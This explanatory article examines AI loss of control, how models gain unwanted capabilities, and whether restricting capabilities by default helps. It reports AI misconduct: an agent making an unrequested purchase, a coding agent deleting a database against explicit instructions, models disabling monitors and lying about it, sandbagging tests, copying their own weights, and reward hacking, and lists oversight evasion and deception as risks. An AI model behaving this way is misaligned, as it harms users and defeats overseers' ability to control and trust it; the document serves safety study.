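# Loss of control over AI systems that acquire unwanted capabilities, and whether restricting capabilities by default reduces the risk

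## What loss of control, unwanted capability and restriction by default mean

In AI safety research, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised this worry in the early days of computing. It has become more pressing because today's systems learn their abilities from huge amounts of data and can often do things that nobody set out to teach them. An unwanted capability is one that the developer did not aim for and the intended use does not need. Some researchers fear that such capabilities could help a system escape human control.

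One proposal for reducing the risk of losing control of AI systems is restriction by default, which means specifying what a system may know or do and withholding everything else. It adapts a rule from computer security called least privilege, under which administrators give a program or an employee only the access that the job requires.

### From training data to agent

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the weights encode patterns that no programmer put there. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, known as "open-weight"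 models, and cannot recall the copies afterwards.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model sees an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict what comes next. To continue a recipe or a piece of program code well, it needs some understanding of cooking or programming, so it learns much more than grammar. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

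The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much good as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own outputs and train it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people who judge the answers, or from an automatic check where one exists, as in arithmetic.

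A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Developers build a system around it, with a chat window, filters and perhaps web access. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. A system becomes an agent when it can pursue a goal in steps. For that it needs tools, such as a browser, a memory or a way to run code, and software that feeds the result of each step back to the model so that it can choose the next action. Developers could restrict capabilities by taking material out of the training data, altering the model's weights, limiting its tools, or designing the whole system to do less.

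### Capability, propensity, affordance and permission

In 2025 a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and Operator bought it without being asked to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, cite the case in a study of loss of control. Four terms they define are enough to analyse it.

A capability is something a system can do when given good instructions and enough resources, whether or not it usually does it. For example, OpenAI's Operator could go through an online checkout. Testers find capabilities by trying to draw them out, so when a system fails a test, the reason may be poor instructions rather than a missing capability.

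Propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability in a given way under real conditions. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as purchases and emails, so the company presumably expected it to make purchases without asking rarely or never, but it did so at least once. Researchers call a system misaligned when its propensities conflict with what its developers or users intend.

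An affordance is a resource or opportunity in a system's environment that allows it to act. To make its purchase, Operator needed a browser, a shop's website and a means of payment. If any one of these had been missing, its skill at checkouts would not have helped. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that can access a social media site and read posts there but has no permission to publish any.

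In the Operator case, the user had asked only for a search, so Operator had no permission to buy in the everyday sense. It did have permission in the technical sense, because the purchase went through. Whether a model follows an instruction depends on its propensities, but limits that the surrounding software enforces on its permissions hold regardless, at least until the model finds a way round the software.

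The same capability can be wanted in a product and unwanted in a particular use of it. OpenAI clearly wanted its agent to be able to buy things, since it had trained the agent to handle purchases, but the capability was unwanted for this user's errand, which required no purchase. "Unwanted" also differs from "emergent", a word that Bengio, Clare and colleagues reserve for capabilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict. An emergent capability may be welcome, and a developer may foresee an unwanted one.

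### Definitions of loss of control

A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control, called the term "poorly defined to date". Four definitions carry some weight with governments. One is in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the review that Bengio chairs; the second edition changed the wording. Another is in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised in July 2026 after a conference with participants from 13 countries. The third is in the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act and lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading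 to Loss of Control*. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote the fourth for the research organisation RAND, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

| Definition | What goes wrong | Can people regain control? | What kind of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | Systems operate "outside of anyone's control" | "No clear path" | General-purpose |
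| Second edition (Bengio and colleagues) | The same | Only at extreme cost, or never | General-purpose |
| Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues) | Systems operate outside human control | "No clear path" | Advanced |
| EU Code (in Barrett and colleagues) | People lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No condition | Any model that the Code covers |
| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" the AI, with potentially catastrophic results | No condition | Autonomous and general-purpose |

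The biggest difference is over recovery. Stix and colleagues test the wordings on a real incident, in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. Read literally, the EU Code covers this, since nobody could reliably direct the agent at that moment. The *International AI Safety Report* does not, because people got control back easily. Even within that series the line has moved. The first edition's "no clear path" left it uncertain whether a very expensive recovery would count, and the second edition's main text settles that it does. (Its glossary still has the old wording, so one document contains both.)

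Stix and colleagues think the literal reading of the EU Code is wrong. Their better argument is legal. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and losing one database meets neither condition. *Signals in the Noise*, by contrast, counts even a chatbot that gets round one of its safeguards as technically a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a broad definition, in which loss of control begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A system could meet that definition without having harmed anybody, though the paper then limits its own study to systems that seek power and resist correction.

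None of the four definitions mentions superhuman ability. The 2025 version of the Singapore Consensus came closest when it referred to advanced systems "such as AGI", meaning AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, but the 2026 version dropped the phrase. Other writers disagree about how capable the AI must be. Stix and colleagues found some who tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) bases its definition on people's ability to set goals and reach them. It argues that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

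It makes sense to leave the level of ability open because, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, the capabilities a system would need to escape control depend on what it can reach and on the safeguards around it. A moderately capable agent that runs a power grid may be harder to control than a highly capable one with no network connection. The drawback is that nobody can say what level of ability should cause worry, and Somani and colleagues report no clear consensus even on which capabilities could lead to loss of control.

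### Active and passive loss of control

Most writers also separate cases by whether the AI itself works against its overseers. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are not working against them, then stop meaningfully overseeing those systems because the decisions come too fast, the decisions are too complex to check, or everyone has come to trust the machine. The *International AI Safety Report* links this to automation bias, the habit of relying on automated recommendations without much scrutiny, and to competition, since a company that checks everything may fall behind one that does not.

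In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do so, or it may happen without anyone intending it. Researchers have focused most on the unintended kind. The second edition's chapter on loss of control covers only active cases, while the Singapore Consensus also includes passive ones.

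Some cases fit neither category well. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes groups of AI systems that compete for resources such as energy or money so quickly that people cannot step in before the resources run out. No system in these groups is fighting its overseers, and misplaced trust is not really the problem either. The paper calls such cases accidental and distinguishes them from adversarial ones.

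The distinction between active and passive loss of control matters for restriction by default. Active loss of control requires a system to have particular abilities, such as deceiving people, breaking into computers or copying itself to other machines. Passive loss of control requires only that a system do ordinary work well enough for people to rely on it. Removing its hacking ability would not help much in the passive case, though limiting which decisions it may make could.

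### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues sort events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). That gives them three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The unasked purchase and the wiped database both belong here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline and recover slowly.
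- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

They reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. They reached this definition by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict scenarios ended in extinction. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level threats. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, so none was a deviation and the exact position of the boundary did not affect the classification.

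The three degrees are useful, but the evidence behind them is thin in two places. Small events may be missing from the scenarios only because people rarely write detailed scenarios about things like a lost database. And although the scheme has two dimensions, severity and persistence, Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same dollar estimate for both, so the plot really has only one. This makes it hard to place a case that is high on one and low on the other. For example, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues mention fears that some agents could soon become something like an invasive species in cyberspace. If nobody could get rid of such agents but they did little damage, the loss of control would be persistent but not severe. Gruetzemacher's version avoids the problem by asking only whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and he notes that the impossible cases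 would not always end in catastrophe.

### The two claims, and restriction by default

The case for restricting AI systems by default rests on the claims that unwanted capabilities raise the risk of loss of control and that withholding capabilities by default lowers it. Either claim could be true without the other. Unwanted capabilities might be dangerous but impossible to withhold, for example because they are inseparable from useful ones or return after a little further training. Or they might add little danger, while limiting what an agent can access still reduces the risk somewhat.

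According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, active loss of control requires a system to have capabilities that could undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Restriction by default acts on the capabilities and the opportunity, but other methods must address the propensity.

Restriction by default, or allowlisting, means naming what a system may know or do and withholding everything else, whereas blocklisting means naming only what is forbidden. (Some writers call allowlisting passive scoping and blocklisting active scoping, terms unrelated to passive and active loss of control.) For a shopping agent, a blocklist might rule out purchases but still let the agent send emails or cancel a subscription, because nobody thought to list those actions. An allowlist might let it open shop pages and read prices, and every other action would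 stay blocked until somebody added it, including harmless ones the user would have liked.

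## How AI systems come to have capabilities nobody asked for

A blocklist covers only the capabilities somebody thought to include, and developers do not have a complete list of what their models can do. The problem begins in pretraining, which strengthens any knowledge or skill that helps the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), whether or not anybody wanted the model to have it.

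### French from an English data set

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the classic case. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit. They deliberately removed non-English pages, but still tested whether the model could translate into French. They gave it a few pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by an English sentence and an equals sign, and took the text it generated next as the translation.

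GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. That beat several systems that other researchers had built to translate without paired examples, though the best such system scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using a bilingual word list.

Radford and colleagues had not expected the model to translate French even this well, so they ran a language detector over its training data. They found about 10 megabytes of French, which is one part in 4,000 of the whole and roughly 1/500 of what researchers in the field normally used. The French appeared in English pages that quoted it. One page, for example, quoted a man who said he was not the cleverest in the world but, as the French put it, no fool, and gave the French phrase beside its translation.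 Such passages pair French with its English meaning, which may be why so little French was enough for the model to learn some translation.

GPT-2 also summarised news articles if the researchers added "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") at the end. The summaries were poor, barely better than three sentences picked at random. But the score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers left the abbreviation out, so the model had learned that people usually write a summary after it. They argue that a large enough model learns to carry out tasks demonstrated in its training text because doing so helps it predict that text.

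GPT-2's French was bad, so although the case is good evidence that stray data can start a capability, it is weak evidence about how far such data can develop one. Alec Radford returned to the case seven years later in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). They point out that a filter applied to whole pages will miss short passages inside them, and conclude more broadly that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately".

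### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

Larger versions of GPT-2 did better than smaller ones. On a set of factual questions, the largest got 4.1% right and the smallest no more than 1%. If unrequested capabilities always grew gradually like this, developers could spot them in small models before building large ones.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparently emergent abilities. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They measure size mostly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute.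 Performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at about five times the compute.

An instructive example is a test called Word in Context, which checks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size of 175 billion weights. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause and proposed training a different kind. Google then trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights and no significant change of design, and it did better than chance, so even the people who knew GPT-3 best had probably misjudged why it failed.

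Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might also appear suddenly as models grow, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of the jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a model might get credit for a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the model gets credit with probability *p*¹⁰.

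| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the right-hand column hardly moves at first and then rises sharply. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about three percentage points to the right-hand column, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 adds about 80. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. At *p* = 0.5 the model completes roughly one task in a thousand, so a test with 100 tasks will usually record no successes.

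Schaeffer and colleagues treat each token of an answer, such as a digit of a sum, as a step. They start from the well-supported observation that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. They write the chance that a model with *N* weights gets one token right as exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* and α are constants and α is negative, so the chance rises gradually towards 1 as *N* grows. If all *L* tokens of an answer must be right, the chance that the whole answer is right is that probability to the power *L*. They admit that the tokens in an answer are not really independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published jumps.

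The 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many apparent jumps in ability as models grow come from how tests are scored. It examines four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers in the same outputs turned the jump into steady improvement. Under the strict scoring, but with many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Many of the claimed jumps had come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and more than 92% of the jumps there appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produces jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any, by using a harsh enough scoring rule.

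This is strong evidence about the arithmetic examples and a good reason to doubt the other examples. It does not show that sudden capabilities are impossible, as Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, but they added that some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where partial credit for intermediate steps is not the issue.

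### The dispute since then

The most detailed reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du and colleagues object to the Brier score, the smooth measure Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so lower is better. Take four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model that always puts 100% on A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. A smooth curve may therefore show a model learning to hedge before it learns any of the subject. Du and colleagues find that abilities appear once the pretraining error falls below a tipping point, and that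 this tipping point remains when continuous scores are used.

Some tasks are also impossible for a network that is too small. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that no transformer can solve, at a given difficulty, with too few layers. No choice of score will make the gain from adding layers gradual. The problem is artificial, though, and it is unclear how many abilities that people care about behave like it.

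Part of the disagreement is over the word "emergent". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), found that researchers use it both for sudden jumps in a score and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Schaeffer's argument applies only to sudden jumps. GPT-2's French was an ability nobody trained for, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

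Newer work has not settled whether abilities emerge suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that progress on some tasks stays discontinuous under other scores. It also raises the question of whether an ability that jumps under one score and climbs smoothly under another should count as emergent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds abrupt changes even in small networks. Results from the 2026 study of multi-hop reasoning fit such transitions, but the study tested too narrow a range of models to be sure. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents emergent abilities as an interesting phenomenon whose suddenness researchers dispute.

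The scoring rule probably accounts for most of the famous jumps in capability, though a few real thresholds exist. For unwanted capabilities, it matters more whether anyone could have predicted them. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a continuous score makes forecasting easier, but someone must first think of the task, build a test for it and run the test on smaller models. For example, nobody at OpenAI was tracking GPT-2's ability in French.

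### Why a smooth curve can still surprise people

All-or-nothing scoring can mislead researchers about how models improve, but it is the score that matters in many real tasks, where failing one step means failing the whole task. If the ten steps in the example were the steps of a cyberattack, a defender who watched the completion rate would see almost no progress until the model was close to completing the attack.

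Something like this happened in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated attack on a corporate network that consists of 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports the results for two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 22 on average and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. By the first measure the new model was better by a bit more than a third. By the second, no model had ever done the task, and now one could. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. (The simulated network had no defenders and no security software, so these figures do not carry over to a well-protected company.)

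Anthropic's own testers describe a similar pattern in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They call the model's ability to write working attacks a "step-change". They were most worried that it could turn software flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. Finding one flaw is a partial success that may harm nobody, and combining the building blocks is the last step in developing an attack.

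Capabilities can also surprise people by arriving quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, assumes that capabilities rise without large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. It does not assume that progress is gradual in calendar time, because AI systems may speed up AI research itself. If they do, capabilities can advance too fast for the people monitoring them to keep up, even without large jumps.

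AI models' hacking abilities have improved faster than AISI forecast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, and AISI could not tell whether the trend had changed or the two models were exceptions.

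In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Mythos was about as capable as one would expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that being able to build a model that large again was in effect a break in the trend. Either way, he thought, its hacking ability had crossed a threshold into being scary. The effects outside the laboratory were abrupt. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

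### Skills that come from training for something else

Unrequested capabilities no longer arise only in pretraining. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply afterward. One is reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically. For example, a model's code can be scored on whether it passes tests. To pass the tests when working on a large, unfamiliar program, a model has to read other people's code, guess where it goes wrong, run it, and keep trying when the first idea fails. Attackers do much the same to find a security hole, but then exploit the flaw instead of repairing it.

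*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the company did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic then withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could first find and repair flaws in their own software. The hacking skills were the reason for giving these organisations access, but they remain an unwanted capability for an ordinary user who wants help with a spreadsheet.

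This is Anthropic's statement about its own training, and outsiders cannot easily check it. It means that Anthropic did not aim for the skill, but the skill could still have come from training. A model that never had a training task labelled "security" has presumably still read a great deal about security on the internet, and ordinary debugging involves some of the same skills.

Developers train other cyber skills into models deliberately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes "purpose-trained" models for approved security researchers, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the general model was already good enough for most of this work, and OpenAI recommends its general-purpose models, with adjusted safeguards, as the starting point for most defenders, including those looking for vulnerabilities.

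Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, its next general model, after safety testing found critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, "critical" means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and that successful runs cost substantially less. These results do not show how much of the skill was a by-product. But if OpenAI had to postpone the release to strengthen its protections, it presumably had not planned for that level of skill by that date.

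Rathi and Radford think that training after pretraining simply draws out capabilities the base model already has. The ten-step example suggests their view may be closer than it looks to that of Bengio, Clare and colleagues, who describe large gains from this later training. Suppose a pretrained model has a success rate of 0.8 on every step of a task, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.99. The model then completes the whole task 90% of the time instead of 11%. One could say that the later training created the capability, since the model usually failed before, but one could equally say that it improved skills the model already had. The difference matters for restriction because a developer who keeps a capability out of pretraining still needs to ask whether later training will build it up from related skills.

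### Why fine-tuning tends to cover a capability

Developers who discover an unwanted capability usually respond with fine-tuning. They train the model on examples of dangerous requests, each followed by a refusal, until it refuses. This changes the model's behaviour, but in the terms of the Operator case, it mostly changes the model's propensity and leaves its capability largely intact.

Training a model to refuse certain requests doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Once the model produces the desired refusal, the error is small and the algorithm nearly stops adjusting the weights, whether or not the knowledge is still there. The smallest change that produces refusals is often one that detects a certain kind of request and triggers a refusal, leaving the knowledge intact. The model also needs some of that knowledge for other tasks, such as helping an administrator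 set up a network.

Leaving a capability untrained does not work much better as a way to remove it. If a company fine-tunes a base model to answer customers' questions about parcels, the model gets no practice in chemistry, but it also gets no training that removes its existing ability in chemistry.

A user can therefore often get the capability back, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the refusals. Somebody who has the weights can also fine-tune the model again to answer. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. They also say that models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to cut out one ability. Shah and colleagues would like to remove dangerous capabilities altogether, but they call the technical means "elusive" so far and fear that removal might harm useful work too much.

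Fine-tuning can also extend a model's abilities beyond the tasks it was trained on. Wei and colleagues trained models on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, and the models then followed instructions for tasks that were not in the mixture. This training made performance worse on models of 8 billion weights or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who had tried it only on small models would have had little reason to expect it to help a large one.

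### Gains after the weights are fixed

A trained model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Prompting is the simplest example. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer. On maths word problems, it outperformed ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion weights. A version that needs no worked examples was published in 2022 and worked on GPT-3, which dates from 2020. People had used GPT-3 for about two years without knowing how to bring out this reasoning skill.

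Tools add to a model's capabilities. A language model is unreliable at long sums, but it does not have to do them itself if it has a calculator or can run code. It needs tools to take actions, as the Operator case showed. OpenAI's definition of the critical level includes the phrase "the right tools and access". AISI notes that it explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access.

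The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, can also check the model's work. If the agent in the ten-step task can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, the success rate for each step rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 66%. With two retries per step, that chance is 92%, though the model itself has not changed. This calculation slightly overstates the gain, since a model that fails a step because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail it again. But it explains why better scaffolding can have an effect similar to that of a new generation of model.

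Longer runs help for similar reasons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI now plots performance against reasoning effort in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, because a single score would hide how much the result depends on effort.

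Users also supply knowledge. GPT-2 translated only after researchers had put sample translations in its prompt, and models have since become far better at learning from material in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who think that supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of such learning with the model's memory and its knowledge of language. If they are right, part of what looks like the model's own ability comes from the prompt. An agent that can search the web can find such material itself, so leaving a subject out of the training data is not enough to keep it out of a running system.

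Memory and cooperation add to these gains. An agent without memory starts every session from nothing, but one that keeps notes can use a password on Thursday that it found on Monday. Several agents that share notes can finish a task that none of them could finish alone, for instance when one gets through the first half and another the second. More attempts help even when agents share nothing. If a single attempt succeeds 3 times in 10, as in AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. That simulation had no defenders, however, and on a real network ten noisy attempts would give defenders ten chances to notice.

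### Why tests before release give a lower bound

Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Shah and colleagues describe an argument from inability, in which a developer shows that a system cannot cause a certain harm and therefore needs no safeguards against it. This argument requires an upper bound on what the model can do, but tests provide only a lower bound, because passing shows that the model has a capability, while failing may only reflect the prompts, tools or budget used in the test.

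Tests can greatly underestimate what a model can do. To compare models fairly, AISI limited each one to 2.5 million tokens per task in its hacking tests. Kumail Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute considers this limit low, having used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and that the newest models gain most from a higher limit. These models also did so well on the available tasks that the tests could no longer measure them properly. A model that passes nearly every task might be slightly more capable than the hardest task requires, or far more capable.

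The tested model may also differ from the one that people use. The success rate that AISI measured on the network attack doubled between two versions of Mythos Preview with the same name. After release, somebody may fine-tune the model, write better scaffolding or find a new way to prompt it, none of which the test report will cover.

AI systems can also have capabilities that nobody tests for. Wei and colleagues point out that researchers probably do not know all the tasks that language models can already perform. Testers look for dangers they have thought of, so their tests, like a blocklist, miss the ones they haven't.

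Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues therefore call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may sandbag, meaning perform below its ability. A low score from such a model may reflect what it tends to do more than what it can do.

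Some behaviour takes too long to appear for a short review to catch it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use inside the company, because long runs on a network are hard to reproduce in advance.

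Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. A model may have seen the answers in training. Radford and colleagues found that between 1% and 6% of the eight-word sequences in common test sets also occurred in GPT-2's training data, which gave its scores a small but consistent lift. Simulated networks without defenders are also easier to break into than real ones. A test result is therefore a lower bound on capability if the test is uncontaminated, but not on the damage the system would do in the world.

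Testers can try to raise the lower bound that their tests place on a system's capabilities. Shah and colleagues would give the testers who play attackers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to compensate for the much greater effort a determined outsider may put in. Testers can also plot performance against budget, since a curve that flattens out gives some evidence of a limit. In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview on the corporate network, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the largest budget tested.

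## How an unwanted capability could lead to loss of control

A hidden capability does no harm unless something uses it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) gives capability, propensity and opportunity as the three conditions for active loss of control. All three must be present, so removing any one of them prevents active loss of control.

The links affect one another, though. A system that is good enough at hacking can create openings that nobody gave it, and a system that can recognise a test may behave well until it is released. A developer who checks each link separately can therefore underestimate the risk from the whole chain.

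### The capabilities that matter for control

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities. The right-hand column spells out why each would make a system harder to control.

| Capability | What the system can do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Make plans, carry them out with tools, delegate, and get past obstacles | A system without them can only give bad answers one at a time |
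| Deception | Systematically cause false beliefs, including about its own actions | Overseers correct only the problems they know about |
| Theory of mind | Infer people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | It helps to predict what an overseer will check |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, its training and its setting | The system may behave differently in tests and in real use |
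| Oversight evasion | Get round monitoring or switch it off | People lose the warning that would prompt them to step in |
| Persuasion | Convince people to believe or do something | A person may grant access that the software refuses |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create and maintain copies or variants of itself | Shutting down one machine no longer stops the system |

The list is explicitly incomplete. It omits hacking, for instance, although Bengio and colleagues elsewhere mention offensive cyber skills as a way for a system to stop people from regaining control.

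By early 2026, researchers had seen simple forms of several of these behaviors in laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitor and then made false statements about having done so. Other models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server. Researchers had set up all these situations, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

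### Why a system might use them

We can predict little about what a system will do from its capabilities unless we also know its propensities. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways bad propensities could arise. Somebody might direct a system to undermine control, out of malice or because they think AI systems should be freer. The system could also be misaligned without anyone intending it, which is the more common worry.

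Misalignment can begin with a badly specified goal. Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something that usually accompanies it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of its answers. The model got better at convincing the raters that its answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A sensible goal can also lead to the wrong result when the training examples are consistent with more than one goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

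Reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the intended task, is closely related to the problem of badly specified goals. Reinforcement learning reinforces a trick that fools the automatic check as much as it reinforces an honest solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a recent example. An agent told to recreate a software package found a flaw in its testing interface, obtained the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Most reward hacks are cruder, but OpenAI reports that they have become more complex as its models have improved.

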